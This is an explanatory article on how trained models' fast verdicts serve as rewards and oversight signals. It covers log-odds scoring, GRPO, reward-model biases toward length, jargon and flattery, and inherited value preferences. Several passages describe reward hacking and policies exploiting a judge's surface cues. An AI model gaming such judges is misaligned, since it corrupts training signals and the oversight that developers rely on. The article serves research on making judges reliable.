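# The reliability of a trained model's fast verdicts as reward and oversight signals

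## What a fast verdict is and how it is used

A fast verdict is a judgment that a trained model gives on a piece of text without first writing out any reasoning. It can be a number, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. Any model that gives fast verdicts counts as a judge, whether it was built only for scoring or is a general-purpose chatbot answering a question. Developers of language models use fast verdicts in very large numbers, mostly where they need more judgments than people could supply and no mechanical test will work. They use the verdicts to train other models, pick one answer out of several, point out faults and flag harmful behaviour.

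Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, Quincy draws 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. A model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged the solution. Its prompt contained the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and ended with "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The verdict was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, high enough to count as acceptance.

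The policy is the model being trained, here the one that wrote 31. The outcome is the fact the verdict should match, here whether 31 is the right total.

### Reading a number off the judge

A one-word answer can yield a number such as 0.82 because a language model computes probabilities before a word is chosen. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Ordinarily a program then picks a token and prints it, but whoever runs a judge can read the probabilities instead.

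Wang subtracted the logit of No from the logit of Yes, which gives the log-odds, the logarithm of P(Yes)/P(No). If a judge gives Yes a probability of 0.60 and No 0.15, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are about 1.39. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts this to 0.80, the probability of Yes when only Yes and No are counted. Log-odds of zero mean that Yes and No are equally likely. Wang also scaled and shifted the log-odds before applying the sigmoid, using constants fitted on answers sampled before training, so the 0.82 is an adjusted figure.

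Whoever sets up the judge has to decide which tokens count as Yes and which as No. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a Google model, match a careless rule for "No", including "not" and "November". In this case, using the careless rule instead of an exact one changed the measure of how well the judge ranks good answers above bad ones by only about 0.001 at most.

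The choice between reading the probabilities and reading the printed word can matter much more. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether answers met particular criteria. Measured against labels from GPT-4o, its printed verdicts had a weighted accuracy of 0.518, and its log-odds, with a cutoff at zero, had 0.766. (A probe, a small classifier that reads the verdict from the model's internal activations, reached 0.875.) Part of the gap may come from printed answers that the program could not parse and counted as invalid. On a second set, of science questions, the printed verdicts and log-odds were almost equally accurate.

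The same trick works with more than two options. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked judges for a quality score from 0 to 9 and used the expected score, the sum of each possible score times its probability:

s = Σ x · p(x)

If a judge puts probability 0.5 on a score of 7, 0.3 on an 8 and 0.2 on a 4, the expected score is 3.5 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 6.7. If it puts 0.5 on a 7, 0.4 on an 8 and 0.1 on a 9 for another answer, the expected score is 7.6. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, so a judge that printed only that score would rate them equally. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods and found the expected score more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the difference. On one benchmark of paired answers, Llama-3.1-8B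 gave both answers the same most likely score in 35% of pairs, and the expected score still picked the better answer in 69% of those pairs.

A reward model does without words altogether. Its developers take a language model and replace the layer that produces token probabilities with one that produces a single number, r. What the number means depends on how they fit it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, describe the usual recipe. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them "chosen" and the other "rejected" by human raters or by another model. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

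P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(1.2 − 0.2), about 0.73. Fitting adjusts the model's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average penalty log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all pairs. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31 and the correction is small, but if the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31 and the update moves the two scores closer together, eventually reversing their order.

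The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. For this reason, Malik and colleagues compared ranks rather than raw scores across reward models. The formula predicts which answer a rater chose. In one of the collections Malik and colleagues trained on, with 270,000 pairs, the rater was GPT-4o. If the raters preferred a wrong answer, the formula rewards the model for giving that answer the higher score.

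### Putting the verdict to work

In reinforcement learning the verdict becomes the reward. Many recent studies use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. A program then turns every score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

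The update makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one, with a limit on how far one update can go. The table below shows one such step for the pictures problem, with a group of four answers. The 0.82 is Wang's figure, and the other three rows are hypothetical. The last column shows what the advantages would be if the reward were 1 for the correct number and 0 for anything else.

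| Answer | Judge's score | Advantage from the judge | Advantage from the correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, with full working | 0.90 | +1.09 | +1.73 |
| 31, with a slip in the last sum | 0.82 | +0.86 | −0.58 |
| 28, which is Quincy's share only | 0.30 | −0.68 | −0.58 |
| Breaks off without an answer | 0.10 | −1.27 | −0.58 |

The judge ranks the correct answer first. But the wrong answer also scores above the group's average of 0.53, so the update reinforces it almost as strongly as the correct one. Over many steps, such errors can add up to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward without the improvement the reward should measure.

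Because the group's mean score is subtracted, a group in which every answer gets the same score gives the policy no training signal, which is a practical reason to use probabilities. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, using a yes/no safety judge for the reward and eight answers per group. When they rounded the judge's probability to 0 or 1, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts. With unrounded probabilities, the share fell to 70–75%. Partial ties are also common. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utity* (2026) gives the example of a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, where 15 of the 28 pairs are tied but the group still carries a signal. In a small pilot with one run per setting, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared four ways of turning a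 verdict into a reward for maths and coding. The bare yes or no gave the smallest average gain in accuracy, 7.3 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the log-odds, and the logarithm of the probability gave the largest.

Best-of-N selection does not change the policy. The policy writes N answers, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers to each prompt. Best-of-4 on the group in the table would return 41. The same four scores that reinforce a wrong answer under GRPO do no harm here, because another answer scored higher than the mistaken 0.82.

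A single score shows little about what is wrong with an answer, so for critique, developers often have the judge answer several narrower questions. In the training runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each health question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge returned a yes or no on every criterion. An answer gains points for meeting criteria that describe good features and loses points for meeting those that describe faults. The total can serve as a reward, and the individual verdicts show where the answer falls short.

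Screening is the simplest use of a fast verdict. Lee and colleagues asked their judge whether a response would meaningfully help cause harm to people, property or society, and recorded p, the probability it assigned to "true". They measured confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p and set a threshold of 0.93. A response with p = 0.03 has a confidence of 0.97, so it would pass on the fast verdict alone. A response with p = 0.60 would fall below the threshold, and in the version of their system with a second judge, it would go to that judge.

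### Why speed matters

Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every answer the policy samples. Lee and colleagues sampled 8 answers to each of 32 prompts at every step for 300 steps, or 76,800 answers in a modest run on a small model. The judge calls for a run with the plain probability reward cost 1.60 to 2.20 US dollars, or two to three cents per thousand answers. Rubrics multiply the number of verdicts, because each criterion needs its own. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports about 7,700 judge requests per training step on medical questions and 6,900 on science questions.

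A judge that reasons before scoring uses more compute than a fast one. Liu and colleagues used 32 Nvidia A100 processors to train their policies and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. Training for 1,200 steps took around 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,800 processor-hours. Their most thorough judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning before each score. A language model can read a whole answer in one parallel pass but needs a new pass for each token it writes, and a fast judge writes at most one. Comparing answers in pairs takes still more compute, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Liu and colleagues put the training time at about six times that of scoring answers singly.

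Most of the judging time does seem to go into writing the assessment. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, trained a judge to replace its written assessment with a sequence of internal vectors about nine times shorter, which cut total judging time by a factor of 6.1 to 7.0. This judge falls between a written assessment and a fast verdict, because it still works through intermediate steps but doesn't put them into words. Waiting for a judge can also slow training. In *SeekJudge* (2026), which covers training agents to operate a computer, most of the time beyond what the agent and its environment needed was spent waiting for the judge.

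### Reasoning judges and programmatic checks

The same model can often serve as a fast judge or as a reasoning judge, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) ran the same models as fast judges, with a 10-token limit and an instruction to reply in one word, and as reasoning judges, with an 8,192-token limit and an instruction to reason step by step. Some recent models cannot serve as fast judges because they always reason and use up the 10 tokens before they reach a verdict.

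Written reasoning before a verdict changes how much one can learn from the verdict's probabilities, whether or not it makes the verdict more accurate. Once a judge has written that an answer is wrong, it is almost certain to print "Incorrect". *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 279 verdicts that followed written reasoning, and the probability of the printed verdict was never below 0.99998. The effect can be less extreme. In their comparison of score readings, Wang and colleagues found that a brief explanation beforehand cut the spread of GPT-4o's scores for single answers from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Log-odds and expected scores are therefore most informative when the judge has not yet written any reasoning.

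A programmatic check works differently from a fast verdict. A unit test, for example, runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the arithmetic problems, Wang used a short program that took the number after the marker "####", or the last number in the text if that failed, and compared it with the known answer. The program rejects a wrong answer such as 31 however well the solution reads. Checks also make mistakes. Wang reviewed 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had rejected, and found that the program had parsed the text incorrectly in 17 of them. These were formatting errors, which a programmer can find and fix.

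A programmatic check works only when there is something definite to compare the answer with. Most judges used in training are reference-free: they receive the question and the proposed answer but no correct answer. (The judges in *SLMJury* did receive one, which makes their task much closer to comparison.) For a maths problem, a researcher can still withhold the known answer from the judge and use it afterwards to audit the verdicts, as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) does. For an essay, a piece of advice or a plan of action, there may be no correct answer to use in an audit.

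Wang's judge gave 0.82 to an answer whose every step was right except the last. It may have checked the sums and missed the error, or it may have responded to a tidy layout and a confident final line, which correct solutions also tend to have. We can't tell which from one verdict. For any fast verdict, we need to ask whether it tracks the outcome and how we would know, since people mostly use judges where they have no other check to compare them with.

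## Tracking an outcome and replaying training history

Training shaped the verdict of Wang's judge whether the judge checked the sums or went by the layout. This is true of any language model's verdict, good or bad, so the objection that a judge "only learned that from its data" doesn't show that its verdict is unreliable. Reliability depends on which cues the judge learned and whether they still indicate the outcome in the cases it now judges.

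A verdict tracks an outcome if it changes when the outcome changes and stays the same when only irrelevant features change. A judge replays its training history if it responds to cues that were rewarded or frequent in training, whether or not they indicate the outcome in the current case. Machine-learning researchers call this replaying shortcut learning and the misleading cues spurious correlations. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes spurious correlations as features that predict the answer in the training data but have no causal connection to the task. A model that relies on them fails on groups of examples where the correlation doesn't hold. For reward models, *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, markers of confidence and stock phrases among the usual cues.

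### The longer answer

Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of a collection's answer pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer then has a static accuracy of 70%, but on pairs matched for length it can only guess, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A judge that reads the content and picks the better answer 70% of the time, whatever the lengths, has the same static accuracy but stays at 70% on the matched pairs.

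| Pairs in the test | Always picks the longer | Goes by content |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer better in 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Matched for length | 50% | 70% |
| Longer answer better in 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Shorter answer always better | 0% | 70% |

Anyone who ran only the test in the top row would think the judges equally good. Real judges usually fall somewhere between the two columns. If a judge goes by length in a share w of the pairs and by content in the rest, it still scores 70% on the original collection, whatever w is. On length-matched pairs its accuracy is

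0.5w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.2w

so a score of 60% there would mean that length decides half of the verdicts.

A judge that always picks the longer answer will be right 70% of the time as long as the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs. But it doesn't track quality, because anyone can reverse its verdict by padding the worse answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies a scheme from the psychologist Egon Brunswik to language models. The scheme treats a judgment J as a weighted sum of cues, J = β₀ + Σ βᵢCᵢ, and separates how well each cue Cᵢ predicts the outcome from the weight βᵢ that the judge gives it. Here length is a moderately good predictor, and the judge gives it all the weight.

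### Changing one thing at a time

Matching for length works only if we already suspect length. A more general test has two halves:

- Change the outcome and hold the surface fixed. The verdict should change.
- Change the surface and hold the outcome fixed. The verdict should stay the same.

For the pictures problem, a tester could change only the final 31 to 41. A judge that tracks correctness should reject the first version and accept the second. The tester could then keep the 31 and make the layout clumsy, or rename Quincy, and the judge should still reject it. Both tests are needed, because a judge that accepts everything never changes its verdict when the surface changes, and a judge whose score jumps at any edit will move in the right direction about half the time when the answer changes.

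Psychologists use a similar pair of standards to assess human experts when the correct answer is unavailable. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call them consistency (similar judgments of similar cases) and discrimination (different judgments of different cases). They cite a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeats, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. These standards are weaker than the two-way test. A judge that scores answers by length is consistent, and it discriminates between long and short answers. To catch it, the tester has to know that the outcome changed and in which direction.

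A judge can respond correctly when a relevant fact changes but do badly when a question is rephrased. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026), a company's report on its own model, describes a judge with about 7 billion parameters that gives probabilities for a set of options without writing any text. Its training data included pairs of examples that differed in either a relevant fact or an irrelevant one. After the first stage of training, the model answered both versions correctly in 97.7% of cases where a fact had changed in a synthetic world with unfamiliar rules. Accuracy was 75.7% on rephrased questions from another set and 44.8% on versions that asked for the logical opposite. Further training raised these last two figures to 85.9% and 71.1%. A developer who had tested only the fact changes would have missed the problem, though the size of the gap means little because the two tests used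 different questions.

Surface and content are often hard to separate. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, point out that paraphrasing an answer can accidentally change what it claims, and that making it clearer may also change its length. They avoid this by leaving both answers unchanged and changing the question. If two answers about photosynthesis appear under a question about tax law, neither is useful, and a good reward model should score them about equally. Any strong preference that remains must come from something other than how well they answer the question. Srivastava and colleagues trained on such pairs, labelled as ties, alongside pairs in which a language model had improved or damaged one relevant quality of an answer.

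Nobody can list every surface feature that a judge might use. *UNMASK* (2026) partly automates the search for the features that text classifiers use. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a short expression that a program can evaluate on any text. A second model then edits texts to test the patterns. The method can find only patterns that a language model proposes, and if a judge passes the surface half of the test, that shows only that it doesn't use the features someone tested.

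Asking the judge for its reasons is not a good substitute. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels such as "new (2025)" or "old (1950)" to answers, and then swapped them. The judges consistently favoured answers labelled "new", but none of their written justifications mentioned the label.

### Kahneman and Klein on human intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, studied the same problem in people, who also give quick verdicts from cues they often can't name. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who found a sound course of action without comparing alternatives. Daniel Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do, until results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. The two psychologists came from opposing camps and expected to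 disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but they mostly agreed.

Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up stored information that gives the answer. In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by questioning them about particular incidents, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

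On this view, intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have high validity, which means that identifiable cues are stably related to later events or to the results of possible actions. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain, as in poker, where a skilled player makes better bets over time even though any one bet can lose.

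A learner can get plenty of feedback and still learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Felt confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on how consistent the information is, so flimsy but repetitive evidence can make people very confident. They recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning it. High confidence can be misleading in language models too. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) links shortcut associations in training text to errors that models make consistently and with high confidence,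 and that persist in larger models.

### The argument for a trained judge

Two recent papers apply these conditions to automated judges, but at different points. Ding and colleagues apply them to the model, as a reason to think that training can produce sound direct judgments. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, use them to decide when human experts are worth copying, and then tune automated judges to match the experts' labels. With two additions for the way developers use judges, the conditions give an argument for trusting a fast verdict:

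1. **Valid cues.** The text in front of the judge contains features that reliably indicate the outcome.
2. **Outcome feedback.** The training labels reported the outcome itself and not a stand-in for it.
3. **Similar cases.** The cases in use resemble the cases in training.
4. **No selection.** Nobody, and no training process, is selecting cases in order to exploit the judge's cues.

Therefore, the judge's fast verdicts probably track the outcome in those cases.

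The conditions of valid cues and outcome feedback come almost directly from Kahneman and Klein. If people supplied the labels, the feedback condition applies to them too, since raters who never had a chance to learn the outcome can't pass it on. The requirement of similar cases matches a distinction in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, which calls a learning environment kind when the information people learn from closely matches the information they later act on, and wicked when it doesn't. The condition of no selection matters because a policy in training changes the answers that the judge sees. A cue that holds for ordinary answers may fail on answers that a policy has learned to write because they score well. Stock prices are a similar case. Kahneman and Klein doubt that public information can predict them, because traders would already have acted on it.

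The word "probably" is needed because a judge can have every opportunity to learn a cue and still fail. Kahneman and Klein allow for this in people when they say that skill will develop in individuals of sufficient talent.

### Four kinds of judging

**Arithmetic checking.** The cues are highly valid, because the problem and the solution together determine whether 31 is right. But the judge has to do the arithmetic to use them, and a fast judge has to do it without writing anything down. People also make mistakes when they skip the working. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that between about 50% and 90% of students, depending on the university, give the intuitive answer of 10 cents.

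Outcome feedback is also easy to supply, because a program can check the answers. Ding and colleagues labelled part of their training data with exact solvers, yet still report that Bongard tends to accept wrong worked answers. A wrong solution can seem plausible, and the cues for plausibility may be easier to learn than those for correctness. How similar the cases are depends on the mistakes in them, so a judge that has seen mostly gross errors may miss a slip in the last line. Selection becomes a worry as soon as the verdict serves as a reward, though not when the judge marks a fixed set of homework.

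In code review, some faults are visible in the code, and others depend on data or systems that the reviewer never sees. Feedback is a bigger problem, because a judge trained on reviewers' approval learns what reviewers approve. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) examined data-analysis notebooks that people had produced with an AI agent. Of the 15 notebooks containing a predictive model, 11 had label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs included information about the answer. None of the people who produced those 11 noticed, though four of them were experts. A judge trained on approval from people like these would learn that notebooks with leakage are acceptable. Labels from running the code would be better, but leakage usually inflates test results, so a developer would need a check designed to detect it.

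Similarity probably holds for some faults and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, and give the example of auditors, who may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. A code judge that reliably catches a missing bracket may still miss leakage. Selection also matters, because training a coding model on the judge's approval can favor code with faults that the judge misses.

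**Taste in prose.** Whether valid cues exist depends on what the verdict is supposed to predict. It may be fairly easy to predict which of two stories a particular group of readers will choose, even though there may be no agreed answer about which is better. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added cues about source, date and social standing to comparisons of answers, and found that verdicts shifted more on creative writing than on factual questions. We would expect this if the judge has less other evidence to use when comparing creative writing. But *The Silent Judge* found no such clear pattern, so the evidence is mixed.

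Still, fast verdicts may work well for matters of taste. Ding and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which people who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts afterwards. If the raters resemble the eventual readers, their quick choices directly show what those readers like. That similarity fails if, say, the raters were paid annotators skimming short answers and the readers want novels. Selection is also a serious threat, because a policy can repeat a pleasing mannerism in every paragraph.

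**Long-range forecasts.** Kahneman and Klein say long-term political forecasting has practically no validity, citing Philip Tetlock's study, in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. If no valid cues exist, the other premises can't help. Feedback is also poor, because an outcome may take decades to arrive, and until then a rater can only reward forecasts that sound sensible. A policy trained on those verdicts can learn to sound sensible without any result to contradict it. Past cases may also be a bad guide to future ones.

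This doesn't extend to every forecast. Mellers and colleagues describe tournaments in which thousands of people answered questions with fixed closing dates, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. The top 2% each year, known as superforecasters, became more accurate when they worked in teams, which is hard to explain by luck alone. The questions had definite answers that arrived soon enough for forecasters to learn from them. A judge of forecasts over months could therefore have the valid cues and feedback that a judge of forecasts over decades may lack.

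### Objections

**Models may generalise beyond their feedback.** A model generalises from its labelled cases, so it might learn to track an outcome that its labels recorded imperfectly. Some evidence supports this. A reward model that Srivastava and colleagues trained with the ties and altered answers described above did better than their comparison models on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change, none of which it had been trained on. Ding and colleagues found that training in simulated environments improved accuracy on held-out test sets, in one case from 45.2% to 73.9%. But they say they have not directly tested how well the model judges the consequences of actions in environments it has never seen.

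Generalisation can also spread a mistake. A judge trained on labels that favour long answers may also favour them in new subjects. The four premises give a reason to expect a judge to track the outcome before anyone has measured whether it does. A judge that violates one of them may still track the outcome, and the two-way test can show whether it does.

**The conditions that make human intuition reliable may not apply to models.** *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) compares language models with human intuition at length, but calls the comparison a heuristic lens, not a literal account of how models work. Models could have an advantage. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) argues that intuition grows from large amounts of repeated experience, which training on text provides. But that experience may lack feedback on outcomes. A model trained on a million code reviews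 learns what reviewers write, but it learns which programs later failed only if the text includes that information.

Machines can also beat people where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Much of the rules' advantage came from always giving the same answer to the same case. Language models are less consistent. Even after Bongard's second stage of training, its answers to a question and a re-expressed version agreed only 89% of the time.

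The argument doesn't depend on any likeness between models and minds, because no learner, human or artificial, can recover an outcome from a text that carries no information about it, and fitting a model to labels rewards it for matching the labels. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for replacing human judgment with an algorithm include some close to the premises above: a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

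The analogy is weakest for confidence, because a developer with enough known outcomes can adjust a model's probabilities by formula, which nobody can do with a person's feeling of certainty. Ding and colleagues did this and cut the average gap between Bongard's confidence and its accuracy from 0.141 to 0.030. They fitted the adjustment partly on development sets of the same kind they used to measure the gap, so it may be larger on other kinds of data.

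**Preference labels may themselves be the outcome.** If a company wants to predict which of two answers its users will pick, the pick is the outcome, and a judge that favours length because those users do is tracking it. So somebody has to say what the outcome is before calling any feature irrelevant. In their model, Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the question and on qualities such as factuality, which rules out length.

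They also assume that if other people repeated the labelling, the link between those qualities and the reward would hold, while correlations with length or format might not. A developer could test this by having new raters label the same answers, or by asking the original raters again after they have checked the facts. A preference for length that persists in both cases is plausibly part of what people want, while one that disappears was probably a habit of the first raters or a result of haste.

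Sometimes the raters keep disagreeing. Goldfarb and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism when it reflects deep differences between informed people. They refer such cases to a larger group of experts and, if that group can't agree, take a majority vote. A judge trained on those labels can track the panel's majority, which may be all anyone can expect of it. The objection is much weaker when a model such as GPT-4o supplied the labels, because few developers train a reward model to find out what GPT-4o would choose.

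## Traces of pretraining and preference data in verdicts

A reward model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, its base model learns to predict a very large body of text. The model is then fitted to preference pairs. Both stages can leave preferences that show up in later verdicts, and researchers can separate their effects by holding one stage fixed and varying the other.

### Values from the base model

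*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard test. Six were built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. In an earlier study, Christian and others had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

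For the new study, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. This time they scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. They took 263 words from one of them, for agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships with others, such as "love" and "family").

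When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. A model that simply gave certain words high scores whatever the question would not show this reversal. Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values, was 0.40 to 0.43, a medium effect.

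The two groups still had a lot in common. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary, the Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and the Llama-based models had 3.67. But the Llama-based models also had an average of 2.33 agency words in their top ten, and the Gemma-based models had none. The second dictionary, with 2,040 words for five moral concerns, gave less clear results. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma-based models did under both kinds of question. This looks more like a preference for the words than for authority as a value.

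If these differences come from pretraining, the base models should already show them before any instruction training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers, and found the same split, with the same reversal, in the base and chat versions of both models.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. Reinforcement learning on a reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, has a known best solution:

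π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π_new(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. So for any two models, the log-ratio of their probabilities shows which reward would have turned one into the other. This is called an implicit reward.

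The raw log-ratio can be largest for tokens that neither model would realistically produce. If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.40 and Gemma gives it 0.05, the log-ratio is log 8, or about 2.1. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁴ would get 11.5. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" about 0.47 and the junk token almost nothing.

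On the "greatest thing" question, the implicit reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B ranked "Freedom" first and "Love" second to last among 85,517 shared tokens. Only a formatting mark ranked lower. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

Preference training reduces the gap, but slowly. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, with identical settings and data. When they used about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed early and then levelled off without closing. Meanwhile, scores rose for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama-based model.

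In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap with Llama remained even at the largest amount of data. Some existing reward models had a striking Gemma–Llama gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

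One-word answers let researchers search a whole vocabulary, but reward models usually score paragraphs. A preference for "freedom" over "love" might hardly affect a comparison of two answers about tax law that differ much more in accuracy and clarity. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, which Christian and colleagues call preliminary evidence that the results carry over to longer text. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model should share its policy's lineage, so a developer who chooses a base model on that advice may give both models the same inherited values.

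### Habits from the preference pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

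This is the surface half of the two-way test, plus a human check in case the feature actually makes an answer better or worse. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote was the gold label.

The four reward models in the study, all trained on Skywork data, picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Three commercial chatbots used as judges were especially susceptible to flattery, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

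Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison. The average was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's, so on average the models favoured answers with more of a feature and people slightly disfavoured them.

To find out where this came from, they examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon is slight, but people in the controlled test chose the jargon version much less often. A plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expert knowledge. When the rewriting adds jargon without adding knowledge, people prefer the plain version, but a reward model that has learned to favor jargon still rewards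 it.

For length, vagueness and flattery, the correlation between the feature and the preferred answer was about the same in the training pairs as in people's choices on the controlled pairs. A simple imbalance in the training labels therefore can't explain why reward models favored vague answers so much more than people did. The extra preference might come from the base model, or from other features that tend to accompany vagueness.

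Judges can also differ in ways that an overall score doesn't show. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four automated judges and found a length bias in all except Skywork's. The paper suggests that such differences may reflect different training.

### Judges and familiar text

A judge may also favour its own answers, or text that resembles them. Both pretraining and later training could cause this, since both affect what a model writes and which text it assigns high probability. But a judge that prefers its own answers may be right, because a strong model often writes the better answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with gold judgments of those answers.

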